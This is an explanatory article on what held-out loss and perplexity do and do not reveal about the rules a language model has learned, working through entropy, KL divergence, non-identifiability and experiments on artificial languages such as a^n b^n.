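# What held-out loss does not show about the rules a language model has learned

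## What does held-out loss measure, and what is a hidden rule?

A language model is a program that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, which may contain a hundred thousand entries. Developers train a large model on trillions of tokens, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Held-out loss is a standard measure of how well the trained model predicts text that is of the same kind as the training text but was kept out of training.

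A low held-out loss shows that a model predicts well, but not how it does so. Text has many unstated regularities, from subject-verb agreement to the layout of a computer program, and more than one procedure can often reproduce the same regularity. Procedures that give the same results on familiar text may give quite different ones on unfamiliar input.

### Next-token prediction and the held-out split

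Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, start from the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green or clear could plausibly follow; refrigerator could not. A language model puts numbers on this intuition. It also assigns a probability to whole sentences and pages, even though it only ever predicts one token ahead, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

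q(x₁ x₂ x₃ …) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · q(x₃ | x₁ x₂) · …

Here q stands for the model's probabilities, the x's are the tokens, and the upright bar means "given".

A fair test needs text that was not used in training, since a model could memorise its training data and predict nothing else. Jurafsky and Martin divide the available text into a training set, a development set on which developers try out changes, and a test set on which they run the finished model once or a very few times. The development and test sets are both held-out text, and both should resemble the text on which people will use the model. Web data is harder to separate because the same paragraph can appear on many pages. For *Paloma*, a benchmark covering 546 kinds of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched their own models' training data for paragraphs that also occurred in the evaluation text,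 and removed every training document that contained one.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

To compute the loss, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm and change the sign. A token that the model predicted with certainty scores 0, and the score grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The held-out loss is the average over all N tokens:

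L = −(1/N) · Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

This average is called cross-entropy. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the held-out text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223. They add up to 2.303, so the average loss is 0.768 nats per token. The token with probability 0.25 accounts for three fifths of the total.

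Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.768, or about 2.15. Some papers report the loss itself as "log-perplexity". One can read a perplexity as a number of equally likely choices. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". They also trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity on held-out articles was 962 for the model that ignores context, 170 for the model that uses the one preceding word, and 109 for the model that uses the two preceding words.

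Cross-entropy scores the probabilities a model assigns, which is not quite the same as scoring whether its answers are right. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model that chooses between two options and always assigns the same probability to the one it selects. By their formula, a model that is right 90 percent of the time but assigns 99 percent to every selection has a loss of 0.47 nats. A model that is right 85 percent of the time and assigns 85 percent to every selection has a loss of 0.42 nats. The less accurate model has the lower loss because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

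### Why a perfect model still has a loss above zero

A perfect language model is better defined as one whose probabilities match those of the source than as one that gives every next word a probability of 1. Jurafsky and Martin describe it the second way in passing, but that could hold only if text were fully predictable. In real text, the water of Walden Pond may be beautifully blue in one book and beautifully clear in another.

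Write p for the true probabilities with which the source produces text. The source's own unpredictability is its entropy, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), where the sum runs over everything the source might produce. In the cross-entropy of a model, outcomes still turn up at their true rates p, but the model's probabilities q go inside the logarithm. Adding and subtracting the same term then splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

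−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/q(x))

loss = entropy + KL divergence

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's distribution matches the data's.

Jurafsky and Martin borrow an example from information theory that illustrates the split between entropy and KL divergence. Someone sends a bookmaker the name of one of eight horses, choosing horse 1 half of the time, horse 2 a quarter of the time, horse 3 an eighth, horse 4 a sixteenth, and each of the remaining four one time in 64. The entropy of this choice is 2 bits. A model that gives all eight horses the same probability has a cross-entropy of 3 bits. The difference of 1 bit is the KL divergence, which a better model could remove, but no model can reduce the cross-entropy below 2 bits.

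Nobody knows p for natural text, so nobody can compute its entropy directly, but any model's loss gives an upper bound on it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) observe that developers now essentially train models to succeed at this guessing game. On a large collection of web text, the losses they measured kept falling as the models got more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off.

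Researchers usually estimate the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach, by fitting a curve to the losses of many models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), an influential paper on how to divide computing power between model size and data, includes a constant in its curve for this floor, the "entropy of natural text". *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor for a collection of recent text at 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English). The best model in that comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. If the fit is right, a better model could reduce the loss by only about 0.016 nats per byte, or some 5 percent. However, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and another collection of text would have a different floor.

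### A language with two hidden rules

Natural text obeys too many regularities to list, so researchers often use artificial languages whose rules they set themselves. A common choice is a^n b^n, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes the language as two rules that hold at once. The equal-counts rule requires as many a's as b's, and the order rule forbids any a after a b. The string abba satisfies the equal-counts rule but breaks the order rule, and aab does the opposite, so neither belongs to the language.

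A training set for a^n b^n is just a list of such strings. Each of the two rules is a hidden rule, meaning a regularity that the training data follow but never state. The division into these two rules is partly a matter of convenience. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study a^n b^n and five other artificial languages, and they acknowledge that a language's rules can be defined in several equivalent ways.

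Held-out loss does show whether a model has learned hidden rules, at least on strings that belong to the language. Suppose a source writes one a and then tosses a coin after every a. On heads it writes another a, and on tails it switches to b's. It then writes as many b's as there were a's, followed by an end marker, with no more coin tosses. The average string has five tokens (two a's, two b's and the end marker) and takes two coin tosses, each of which adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A perfect model of this source therefore has a loss of 2 × 0.693 / 5, or 0.277 nats per token. A model that follows the order rule but ignores the counts gives equal probability to another b and the end marker after every b. This is equivalent to two more tosses in the average string, which doubles the loss to about 0.55. A developer who measured 0.277 could safely conclude that the model gets the counts right on strings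 of the kind it trained on.

### Off-distribution inputs, rival rules and shortcuts

A prompt is text that a user gives a model to continue. The prompt abaa breaks the order rule, and no continuation can repair that. The equal-counts rule can still be satisfied, since the prompt has three a's and one b, and adding bb gives abaabb. Mészáros and colleagues use the similar prompt bbaab, which one more a would balance. Researchers call it rule extrapolation when a model follows one rule of a language after the prompt has broken another. Trained models do this some of the time.

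The source produces strings that begin with aaab, so that prompt is on-distribution. No string from the source begins with abaa, so that prompt has zero probability under the training data and is off-distribution. Most held-out text is new to the model but still on-distribution. A string can also be off-distribution for practical purposes when its probability is slightly above zero, such as forty a's followed by forty b's, which the coin-tossing source produces less than once in a trillion strings. The border is much harder to draw for natural text, and Mészáros and colleagues concede that even a definition is not obvious.

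Two procedures could continue a prompt that already contains a b. The balancing procedure adds whichever letter has appeared less often until the counts match, then stops. The opening-run procedure counts only the a's before the first b, adds b's until there are at least that many b's in total, then stops.

| Prompt | On-distribution? | Balancing procedure adds | Opening-run procedure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
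| aaab | yes | bb | bb |
| aabb | yes | nothing | nothing |
| abaa | no | bb | nothing |
| bbaab | no | a | nothing |

These are rival rules, meaning they make the same predictions on the training distribution and different ones elsewhere. Both fit every string the source could produce, so the data give no reason to call either the real one.

A shortcut is a simple cue that gives the right answer on the training distribution and fails outside it. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what someone considers the right answer. If a developer wants a model to balance the letters in any string, the length of the opening run is a shortcut, because it gives the correct number of b's throughout the training data but the wrong number after abaa. The same behaviour is as intended if the developer wants the b's to match the opening run.

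### Why developers rely on loss

Developers have good practical reasons to watch held-out loss. Jurafsky and Martin consider a trial in the actual application the best test of a model, but such trials are often very expensive, whereas measuring the loss requires only running the model over held-out text. They add that lower perplexity usually goes along with better performance on tasks but doesn't guarantee it.

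The loss is also more predictable than most other measurements of a model. It falls smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, and a short formula can fit the curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits the form L₀ + k·C^(−m), where C is the computing power, L₀ is the estimated floor of the loss, and k and m are constants.

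Finally, held-out loss can be used to compare models, within limits. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. In the three-token example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. If another model split the same text into six tokens and gave it the same total probability, its loss per token would be half as large, 0.384, although it predicted the text no better. Measuring loss per byte removes part of this problem. The preparation of the text also matters. Magnusson and colleagues found that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers from another. These problems mostly do not arise between successive runs of one model family that use the same vocabulary and held-out text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) has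 proposed on behalf of OpenAI that developers also use perplexity across companies to inform shared safety standards.

Held-out loss is an average, so large differences between models may not show up in it, even on ordinary text. Of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues compared, three had almost the same loss per character once they had more than 1,000 characters of context, yet the models differed markedly when they had fewer than 100. A prompt such as abaa never occurs in the held-out text, so it does not affect the average, and two models with the same loss can respond to it differently.

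## Why can two models with the same loss follow different rules?

Held-out loss is an average over text from one source, so each context counts in proportion to how often the source produces it. Reizinger and colleagues use this fact to argue mathematically that language models are non-identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that more than one model can reach the lowest possible held-out loss, even with unlimited data. They describe three ways this can happen. Two models may differ only on prompts that never occur, or only on prompts that almost never occur, or they may compute the same probabilities with different parameters and so respond differently to further training.

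### Prompts that never occur

The KL divergence between a source and a model is a weighted sum over contexts. Write s for a context, meaning everything that precedes the next token, and p(s) for the probability that a text from the source begins with s. Write KL(s) for the divergence between the source's next-token probabilities after s and the model's. Then

KL divergence over a whole text = Σ p(s) · KL(s)

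A context with p(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model predicts after it. For a^n b^n, the prompt abaa is such a context. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the prompt. For abaa this is zero divided by zero, so the source does not define a correct continuation. A model still assigns probabilities to continuations of abaa, because it accepts any text as input.

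Two models can match the coin-tossing source exactly on every string of the language and still complete the impossible prompt abaa differently. One follows the balancing procedure and adds bb, while the other follows the opening-run procedure and stops. Both have a loss of 0.277 nats per token, and more training data or a larger test set from the same source would not separate them. Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability. It applies to every property that depends only on how a model completes impossible prompts, including rule extrapolation.

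This also holds for imperfect models. An imperfect model has a positive KL(s) in some contexts that occur, but its behaviour after abaa still has zero weight in the loss. Any two models that make the same predictions in every context that occurs have the same loss, high or low, even if they complete abaa differently.

If every finite string has some positive probability, only one set of next-token probabilities gives the minimum loss, so this kind of non-identifiability disappears. Natural text is probably closer to this situation than a^n b^n is. People publish typing errors, random characters and sentence fragments, so few strings are strictly impossible. For models of natural text, prompts with tiny but nonzero probability are therefore more relevant than impossible ones.

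### Prompts that almost never occur

A model with a KL divergence of exactly zero has to match the source in every context that can occur, however rare, but a model with a KL divergence slightly above zero can differ from the source in some of them. Reizinger and colleagues therefore introduce a looser notion, ε-non-identifiability, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if another distribution q lacks the property even though KL(p‖q) ≤ ε. A property here is anything that a distribution either has or lacks.

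This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, a model that gives the word "blue" a probability of exactly 0.3 after some prompt loses that property at the slightest change. The definition is interesting only when applied to a property that people care about. Reizinger and colleagues chose in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters.

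They took their setting from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, gives the highest probability to "Polish". Such a prompt is unlikely as ordinary text, because a biography typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while the prompt jumps from a nationality to another person's name.

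In the mathematical version, the source draws a hidden "concept" for each document. The concept fixes a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among unobserved states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of n examples that share a concept, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break, and then a test input. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that matches this source exactly will answer correctly if n is large enough and the concept is distinct enough from the others. Each further example adds evidence for the right concept, which outweighs the distortion from the unnatural jumps between examples.

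The proof assumes an exact match, but Proposition 3.1 of Reizinger and colleagues concerns models that match almost exactly. For any ε > 0, once n is large enough, some distribution qₙ has KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ ε but gives its highest probability to a wrong answer after a prompt with n examples.

The proof constructs qₙ by copying p everywhere except at the answer to such a prompt. Suppose p assigns probability a₁ to the best answer and a₂ to the runner-up. For a very small δ, qₙ assigns (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 to the best answer and (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2 to the runner-up. If a₁ is 0.90, a₂ is 0.06 and δ is 0.002, the new probabilities are 0.479 and 0.481. Their total is still 0.96, but the original runner-up is now more likely than the best answer.

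The change roughly halves the probability of the right answer at worst. After such a prompt it therefore adds at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the KL divergence for the whole text is at most about 0.69 times the probability that a text has the form of the prompt. This probability shrinks quickly as n grows, because a delimiter has to turn up at exactly the right place after every example. If the chance of that is at most c each time, with c below 1, the chance of n delimiters in the right places is at most cⁿ, and

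KL(p‖qₙ) ≤ about 0.69 · cⁿ

With c = 0.5, the bound is 0.00068 nats for ten examples and 0.00000066 nats for twenty. These figures are for the whole text, so the effect on the loss per token is smaller.

The proposition has two weaknesses. First, it supplies a different qₙ for each n, and a distribution that fails with exactly twenty examples may succeed with nineteen or twenty-one. Swapping the top two answers for every prompt length from n₁ upwards easily fixes this. The added divergences then form a geometric series, which for c = 0.5 sums to only twice its first term. Second, qₙ is only slightly wrong. In the numerical example, sampling from qₙ would still give the right answer 48 percent of the time. A model that puts high probability on a wrong answer has a higher loss, but the increase is still very small if the relevant contexts are rare enough.

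### How little a rare behaviour adds to the loss

Suppose that some behaviour matters in a fraction d of all contexts, and that in those contexts the source always continues in the same, right way. A perfect model gives the right completion a probability of 1. Another model gives it only r and is perfect everywhere else. Its loss is higher by

d · ln(1/r)

If a behaviour matters in one context in a million, and a model gives the right completion there a probability of 0.01 instead of 1, its average loss increases by 0.000001 × 4.6, or about 0.0000046 nats.

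Even this difference might not show up on a test set. In a set of 256,000 independently drawn contexts, the expected number of relevant ones is 0.256, and the chance of drawing none is (1 − 0.000001)^256,000, or about 77 percent. If there are none, the two models have identical measured losses. A tester would need about three million contexts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one relevant context.

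If the set of 256,000 does contain one relevant context, the measured loss rises by 4.6/256,000, or 0.000018 nats. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, their average over the test set has a standard error of about 0.004 nats, roughly 200 times that increase. A tester who examined that one context separately would see the error, but would need a reason to examine it.

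Rare contexts can still matter in practice, because a service that handles a billion requests would meet a one-in-a-million situation about a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it processes billions of requests. This problem affects any test that samples ordinary inputs, not only held-out loss. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even simulations of real deployment have limited statistical resolution for very rare behaviours.

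### The same function with different parameters

Two models can also give identical outputs on every possible input but have different parameters, which Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. No test of their outputs could tell the two models apart, but they might behave differently after fine-tuning.

A model with four parameters is enough to show the effect. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

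f = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

In model A, all four parameters equal 1. In model B, u₁ is 10, v₁ is 0.1, and the other two equal 1. Both models compute x₁ + x₂. If we fine-tune both on a single example in which x₁ and x₂ are 1 and the desired output is 3 instead of 2, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its influence on the output. Each product uv therefore grows at a rate proportional to u² + v². In model A, this quantity starts at 2 for both products. In model B, it starts at about 100 for the first product and 2 for the second, so nearly all of the change goes into the first.

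| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | x₁ + x₂ | 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Model B | x₁ + x₂ | 1.98x₁ + 1.02x₂ | 3 | 1.98 |

Both models fit the new example, but they have learned rival rules from it.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that language models with equal loss can perform differently on new tasks. They also analysed by hand a small network that must recover one masked bracket in a string with equal numbers of left and right brackets. One solution uses two neurons to compute the surplus of left brackets over right ones. Another combines the outputs of many neurons with random weights to get the right answer. Both solve the original task perfectly. If the new task is to compute the surplus in an arbitrary string of brackets,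 the two neurons in the first solution already provide the information needed, whereas the random neurons have no particular relation to the task.

Nearly equal outputs are even weaker evidence that two models work the same way inside. Many models turn the context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare it with a similar list for each possible next token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, under a mild condition their embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, a kind of change of coordinates. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this result does not extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct pairs of models whose embeddings stay fixed and have no such linear relation, while the KL divergence between the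 models shrinks towards zero.

### What a low loss does guarantee

The weighted sum that leaves abaa out still limits how badly a model can do in common contexts. Neptune's *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization [Paper Reflection]* (2025), a commentary from the team behind the position paper, therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that comparing models by their test loss is "nearly meaningless".

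Let Δ be the model's KL divergence per token, which is the part of its loss above the unavoidable minimum. Δ is a sum over contexts with no negative terms, so the contexts in which a behaviour matters contribute at most Δ. If they make up a fraction d of all contexts, and the model gives the right completion the same probability r in each, then d · ln(1/r) ≤ Δ, so r is at least e^(−Δ/d). For Δ = 0.01 nats per token, the lower bound on r is as follows.

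| The behaviour matters in | The right completion has a probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 1 context in 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 context in 100 | 0.37 |
| 1 context in 1,000 | 0.000045 |
| 1 context in 1,000,000 | practically 0 |

A more general bound comes from Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider any test that looks at a prefix and the next k tokens and returns yes or no, for example a check for a grammatical error. The source and the model each continue the same prefixes, which come from the source. The difference between their rates of "yes", averaged over all prefixes, is at most

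√(k · Δ / 2)

The proof has three steps. The two rates differ by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of continuations. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence over k tokens is the sum of the divergences at each token, and this sum is at most kΔ on average.

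With Δ = 0.001 and k = 20, the bound is 0.1. If a test finds an error in 5 percent of the source's continuations, it will find one in at most 15 percent of the model's. The bound is tighter for a hidden rule that the source never breaks. If the model breaks the rule with probability v, the divergence over those k tokens is at least ln(1/(1 − v)), which is never less than v. The model's average rate of violations is therefore at most kΔ, or 2 percent here.

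Cao and Vempala also prove a result about training recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. If training minimises the loss over networks of a suitable size, no test on k tokens that a sufficiently small network can carry out will distinguish the model from the source by more than a chosen margin. In their example, the training text consists of mathematical derivations. If a small network can check such derivations, a model with minimal loss will produce correct ones, up to that margin. This is a substantial guarantee about hidden rules, but it applies to prefixes that the source produces, and the common ones count most.

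Guarantees of this kind weaken as the text gets longer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that the KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a response and the model's, so it can be small even when the ratio is enormous for a few responses. They show that the share of the source's responses whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of N or more is at most KL/(ln N − 1). If the KL divergence over a whole response is 0.1 nats, the model underestimates at most 1.7 percent of responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. But at 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 10 nats, and the bound exceeds 100 percent.

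There is also a practical obstacle: as Chen and colleagues note, nobody can compute Δ without knowing the source's true probabilities.

### The saturation regime and the distance to the minimum

Liu and colleagues coined the term "saturation regime" for when a model's output equals the true conditional probabilities, so that its loss equals the entropy of the source. Multiple models can reach this minimum loss on held-out data and still differ in other properties. Reizinger and colleagues argue that researchers should study language models in this regime and ask which of those properties a model has. They contrast it with the interpolation regime, studied in earlier theory of neural networks, where many models fit the training data perfectly and the open question is whether a given model also predicts held-out data well.

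One objection is that real models never reach the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues approached it by using simplified data with known probabilities, and they acknowledged in 2022 that reaching it on real large-scale data was computationally challenging. Current models may be much closer, but it is hard to say how close. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimates that the floor, or lowest achievable loss, on its collection of recent text is between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. If a model had a loss of 0.35 on this text, anywhere from about 5 to 26 percent of that loss could still be avoidable. The estimate also depends on the formula used. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), which studies models trained on computer code, a formula of the widely used Chinchilla type gives a substantial floor, while a rival formula called Farseer gives one close to zero.

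Xie and colleagues' proof of in-context learning requires a model to reach the exact minimum of the loss. Reizinger and colleagues show in Proposition 3.1 that the conclusion can fail if the model only gets close to that minimum. Yet real models do learn in context, although their loss is at best nearly optimal. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that they do so because of inductive biases, the built-in preferences of the architecture and the training method.

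The central argument holds despite the objection, because completions of impossible prompts have zero weight at any level of loss, not just at the minimum. A loss above the minimum also leaves more room for disagreement, since two models can reach the same average by making different mistakes on ordinary text. The objection does establish that a difference in loss between today's models can still reflect a real difference in how well they predict common text. In the saturation regime, no such differences would remain, and comparing losses would be pointless.

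### Does training find the models that the argument constructs?

The argument proves that models with equal or nearly equal loss and different behaviour exist, but not that training would produce them. Reizinger and colleagues constructed qₙ by altering a formula, and gradient descent might never reach anything like it, as they acknowledge. Training reaches some of the models at the minimum more often than others. They compare these inductive biases to a prior distribution, the probabilities one assigns to the candidates before seeing any data.

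Liu and colleagues analysed where training ends up under stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small random batch of text. Because the batches differ, the parameters keep moving even at the minimum loss. They proved that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the parameters drift among the equally good solutions towards flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. In their bracket example, the flattest solution is the one that transfers to the new task. Researchers have also proposed that training generally favours simple solutions. Such tendencies could make training far more predictable than the mathematics of non-identifiability suggests.

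But ordinary training does produce models that differ. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* compares models that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. Their predictions disagree even on ordinary text, and a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the disagreement by only about 17 to 37 percent, depending on the model family. In one of these families, the disagreement was greater on specialised material such as chess games and computer-checked proofs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers that performed about equally well and found that some had markedly different embeddings, though wider networks tended to be more alike in a separate experiment on artificial data. Xie and colleagues found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same loss on their artificial training distribution.

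One theoretical result, from Veličković and colleagues, applies directly to trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They study the task of copying a string of zeros and ones, assuming a common way of encoding token positions and a model that always outputs its most probable token. Suppose that such a model correctly and confidently copies an endless series of ever longer strings, each extending the last. Then for every sufficiently long string in the series, there is another of the same length that the model copies wrongly, with almost the same loss. This happens because changing one token in a very long input hardly affects the model's output. The model therefore responds in nearly the same way to a string of zeros and to the same string with its last digit changed to 1, and the one wrong digit adds little to a loss averaged over the whole string.

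Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. As the strings grew longer, the probability of correctly copying the string with the final 1 fell sharply, while the loss on that string approached the loss on the all-zero string. Further training may not help much. They prove that if the loss on correctly copied strings tends to zero as the strings get longer, the training signal from miscopied strings does too.

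This result compares one model's loss on two inputs, whereas the a^n b^n argument compares two models. The direct evidence for that argument comes from Reizinger and colleagues, who trained transformers on a^n b^n with and without extra examples that broke the order rule. The models had nearly equal losses but very different rates of rule extrapolation.

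## What happened when models were trained on artificial languages with known rules?

Because researchers set the rules of an artificial language, they can check which rule a trained model follows on any prompt, and they can often calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Reizinger and colleagues trained Transformers on a^n b^n, a language in which each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The models came close to the lowest possible loss, but when a prompt had already broken the rule that a's come before b's, they restored equal counts in only 43.7 percent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds.

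### Helpful and harmful extra training

The training set contained all 128 strings in the language that are up to 256 letters long. The models were tiny, with five layers, ten numbers to represent each token and roughly 100,000 parameters. Each model went through the training set 50,000 times.

Reizinger and colleagues used all 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's as test prompts. Only five of them can begin a string of the language: aaaaaaaa, aaaaaaab, aaaaaabb, aaaaabbb and aaaabbbb. The other 251 are off-distribution. The researchers counted a completion of one of these 251 as a success if the whole string, including the prompt, had as many a's as b's.

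They also trained two more versions of the model on additional strings that each began with an off-distribution prompt of eight letters. The training loss for these strings covered only the predictions after the eighth letter, so the models learned how to continue such prompts without learning to expect them. The continuations made the counts equal in the helpful version's training strings and left one letter too many of one kind in the harmful version's.

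| Training | Validation loss | Off-distribution prompts completed with equal counts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| With harmful strings | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| With helpful strings | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The three losses are close, and Reizinger and colleagues describe them as approximately the same. But the version with the lowest loss also followed the rule most often, and its loss was 0.0016 lower than with ordinary training, a difference larger than the standard deviation between runs of either version. Judging from this table alone, the loss may track the rule to some extent.

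All 128 strings are equally likely, so the lowest possible average loss is ln 128 = 4.85 nats per string. The reported loss is averaged over about 257 positions, because the software fills up shorter strings with padding tokens, which are easy to predict. The lowest possible reported loss is therefore 4.85/257, or about 0.0189 nats per position, and all three versions are slightly above it. The training set contained every string up to the maximum length, so it included all the validation strings. This overlap doesn't weaken the argument, which concerns models that match the whole distribution, because these 128 strings are the whole distribution.

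Unlike the constructed distribution qₙ, the helpful and harmful versions are networks that gradient descent reached. But their behaviour differed partly because their training data did, so they do not show that ordinary training would produce both. The ordinary runs are better evidence that ordinary training can produce different behaviour, because they differed only in their seed and still ranged from 34 to 63 percent.

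### What a score of 43.7 percent means

Reizinger and colleagues call this result better than chance, which they put at zero because untrained models never succeeded. A more demanding baseline is a model that always stops immediately. Of the 251 off-distribution prompts, 69 already have four a's and four b's, for example abababab. The model would get only those right, for a score of 27.5 percent.

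The opening-run procedure, which matches the b's to the a's before the first b, also scores exactly 27.5 percent, because on these prompts it ends with equal counts only if the counts were equal from the start. The balancing procedure would score 100 percent. Every ordinary run scored between the two. The worst scored 34 percent, and the best was still far below 100. A model that scored 43.7 percent and correctly stopped after all 69 balanced prompts would have balanced only about 41 of the other 182, or 22 percent. Ordinary training therefore seems to have produced either something between the two procedures or different procedures for different prompts.

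### Six languages and five architectures

Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment to six languages and five architectures, with five seeds for each combination. The architectures were the Transformer; the LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates a memory as it reads; the xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM; Mamba, a newer design that also carries a running memory; and a linear model, which never reached a low loss. In each language, they gave the models prompts that broke one rule and checked whether the completed string kept the other. The table compares the LSTM with the Transformer. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks every token with equal probability.

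| Language and the rule that could still hold | Chance | LSTM: loss | LSTM: rule kept | Transformer: loss | Transformer: rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any letters; even number of a's | 50% | 0.276 | 86% | 0.277 | 45% |
| b's, then a's; even number of a's | 50% | 0.037 | 100% | 0.039 | 7% |
| a^n b^n; equal counts | 15% | 0.019 | 38% | 0.022 | 66% |
| Nested and [ ]; every [ ] properly closed | 13% | 0.266 | 54% | 0.273 | 98% |
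| a^n b^n c^n; equal counts | 0.3% | 0.017 | 7% | 0.024 | 19% |
| Paired and [ ], nesting not required; every [ ] closed | 13% | 0.645 | 100% | 0.640 | 98% |

On a^n b^n, the Transformer has a slightly higher loss than the LSTM but extrapolates the equal-counts rule much better. On a^n b^n c^n, too, the model with the lower loss extrapolates worse. In the second language, however, the LSTM has the lower loss and also follows the rule far more often. So the model with the lower loss extrapolates the rule better in some languages and worse in others.

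The results on a^n b^n also illustrate non-identifiability most clearly in these experiments. The LSTM, the xLSTM and Mamba all have a loss of 0.019, which matches the calculated floor to three decimal places, so they had practically nothing left to learn from the training distribution. All three completed every ordinary prompt correctly, but after off-distribution prompts they restored equal counts 38, 44 and 30 percent of the time, respectively. Mamba's score is close to the opening-run procedure's 27.5 percent. The seed mattered as much as the architecture. The five LSTM runs had the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores on off-distribution prompts had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

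All of these models also followed the order rule within the text they added. After a prompt such as abbb, they might add aa but never abaa. The balancing and opening-run procedures would both do this, so this result does not distinguish them.

### Why a parity error costs so little loss

In the first language in the table, strings start with b and contain an even number of a's. The models differed on this language even when given ordinary prompts. The LSTM's completed strings had an even number of a's 93 percent of the time and the Transformer's 39 percent, but their losses were 0.276 and 0.277. Errors on ordinary strings must raise the loss, so we need to explain why the Transformer's errors raised it so little.

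The three letters after the initial b can be chosen in eight ways, four of which contain an even number of a's: bbb, aab, aba and baa. If the source picks among these four at random, a perfect model has a loss of ln 4 nats per string. A model that ignores parity (whether the count is even or odd) spreads its probability over all eight and has a loss of ln 8. The difference is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It would be the same for strings of 200 letters, because half of all possible strings have an even count at any length.

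This agrees with the earlier bound for a rule that the source never breaks, ln(1/(1 − v)), which is ln 2 for a model that breaks the rule half the time. A short proof in *PCFG vs LLM*, an undated research note, implies that an otherwise perfect model has an excess loss of exactly ln(1/(1 − v)) per string.

Mészáros and colleagues average the loss over all positions, including padding, so these 0.69 nats become about 0.69/257 = 0.0027 nats per position. Ignoring the rule therefore adds less to the loss than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.007 for the LSTM and 0.005 for the Transformer.

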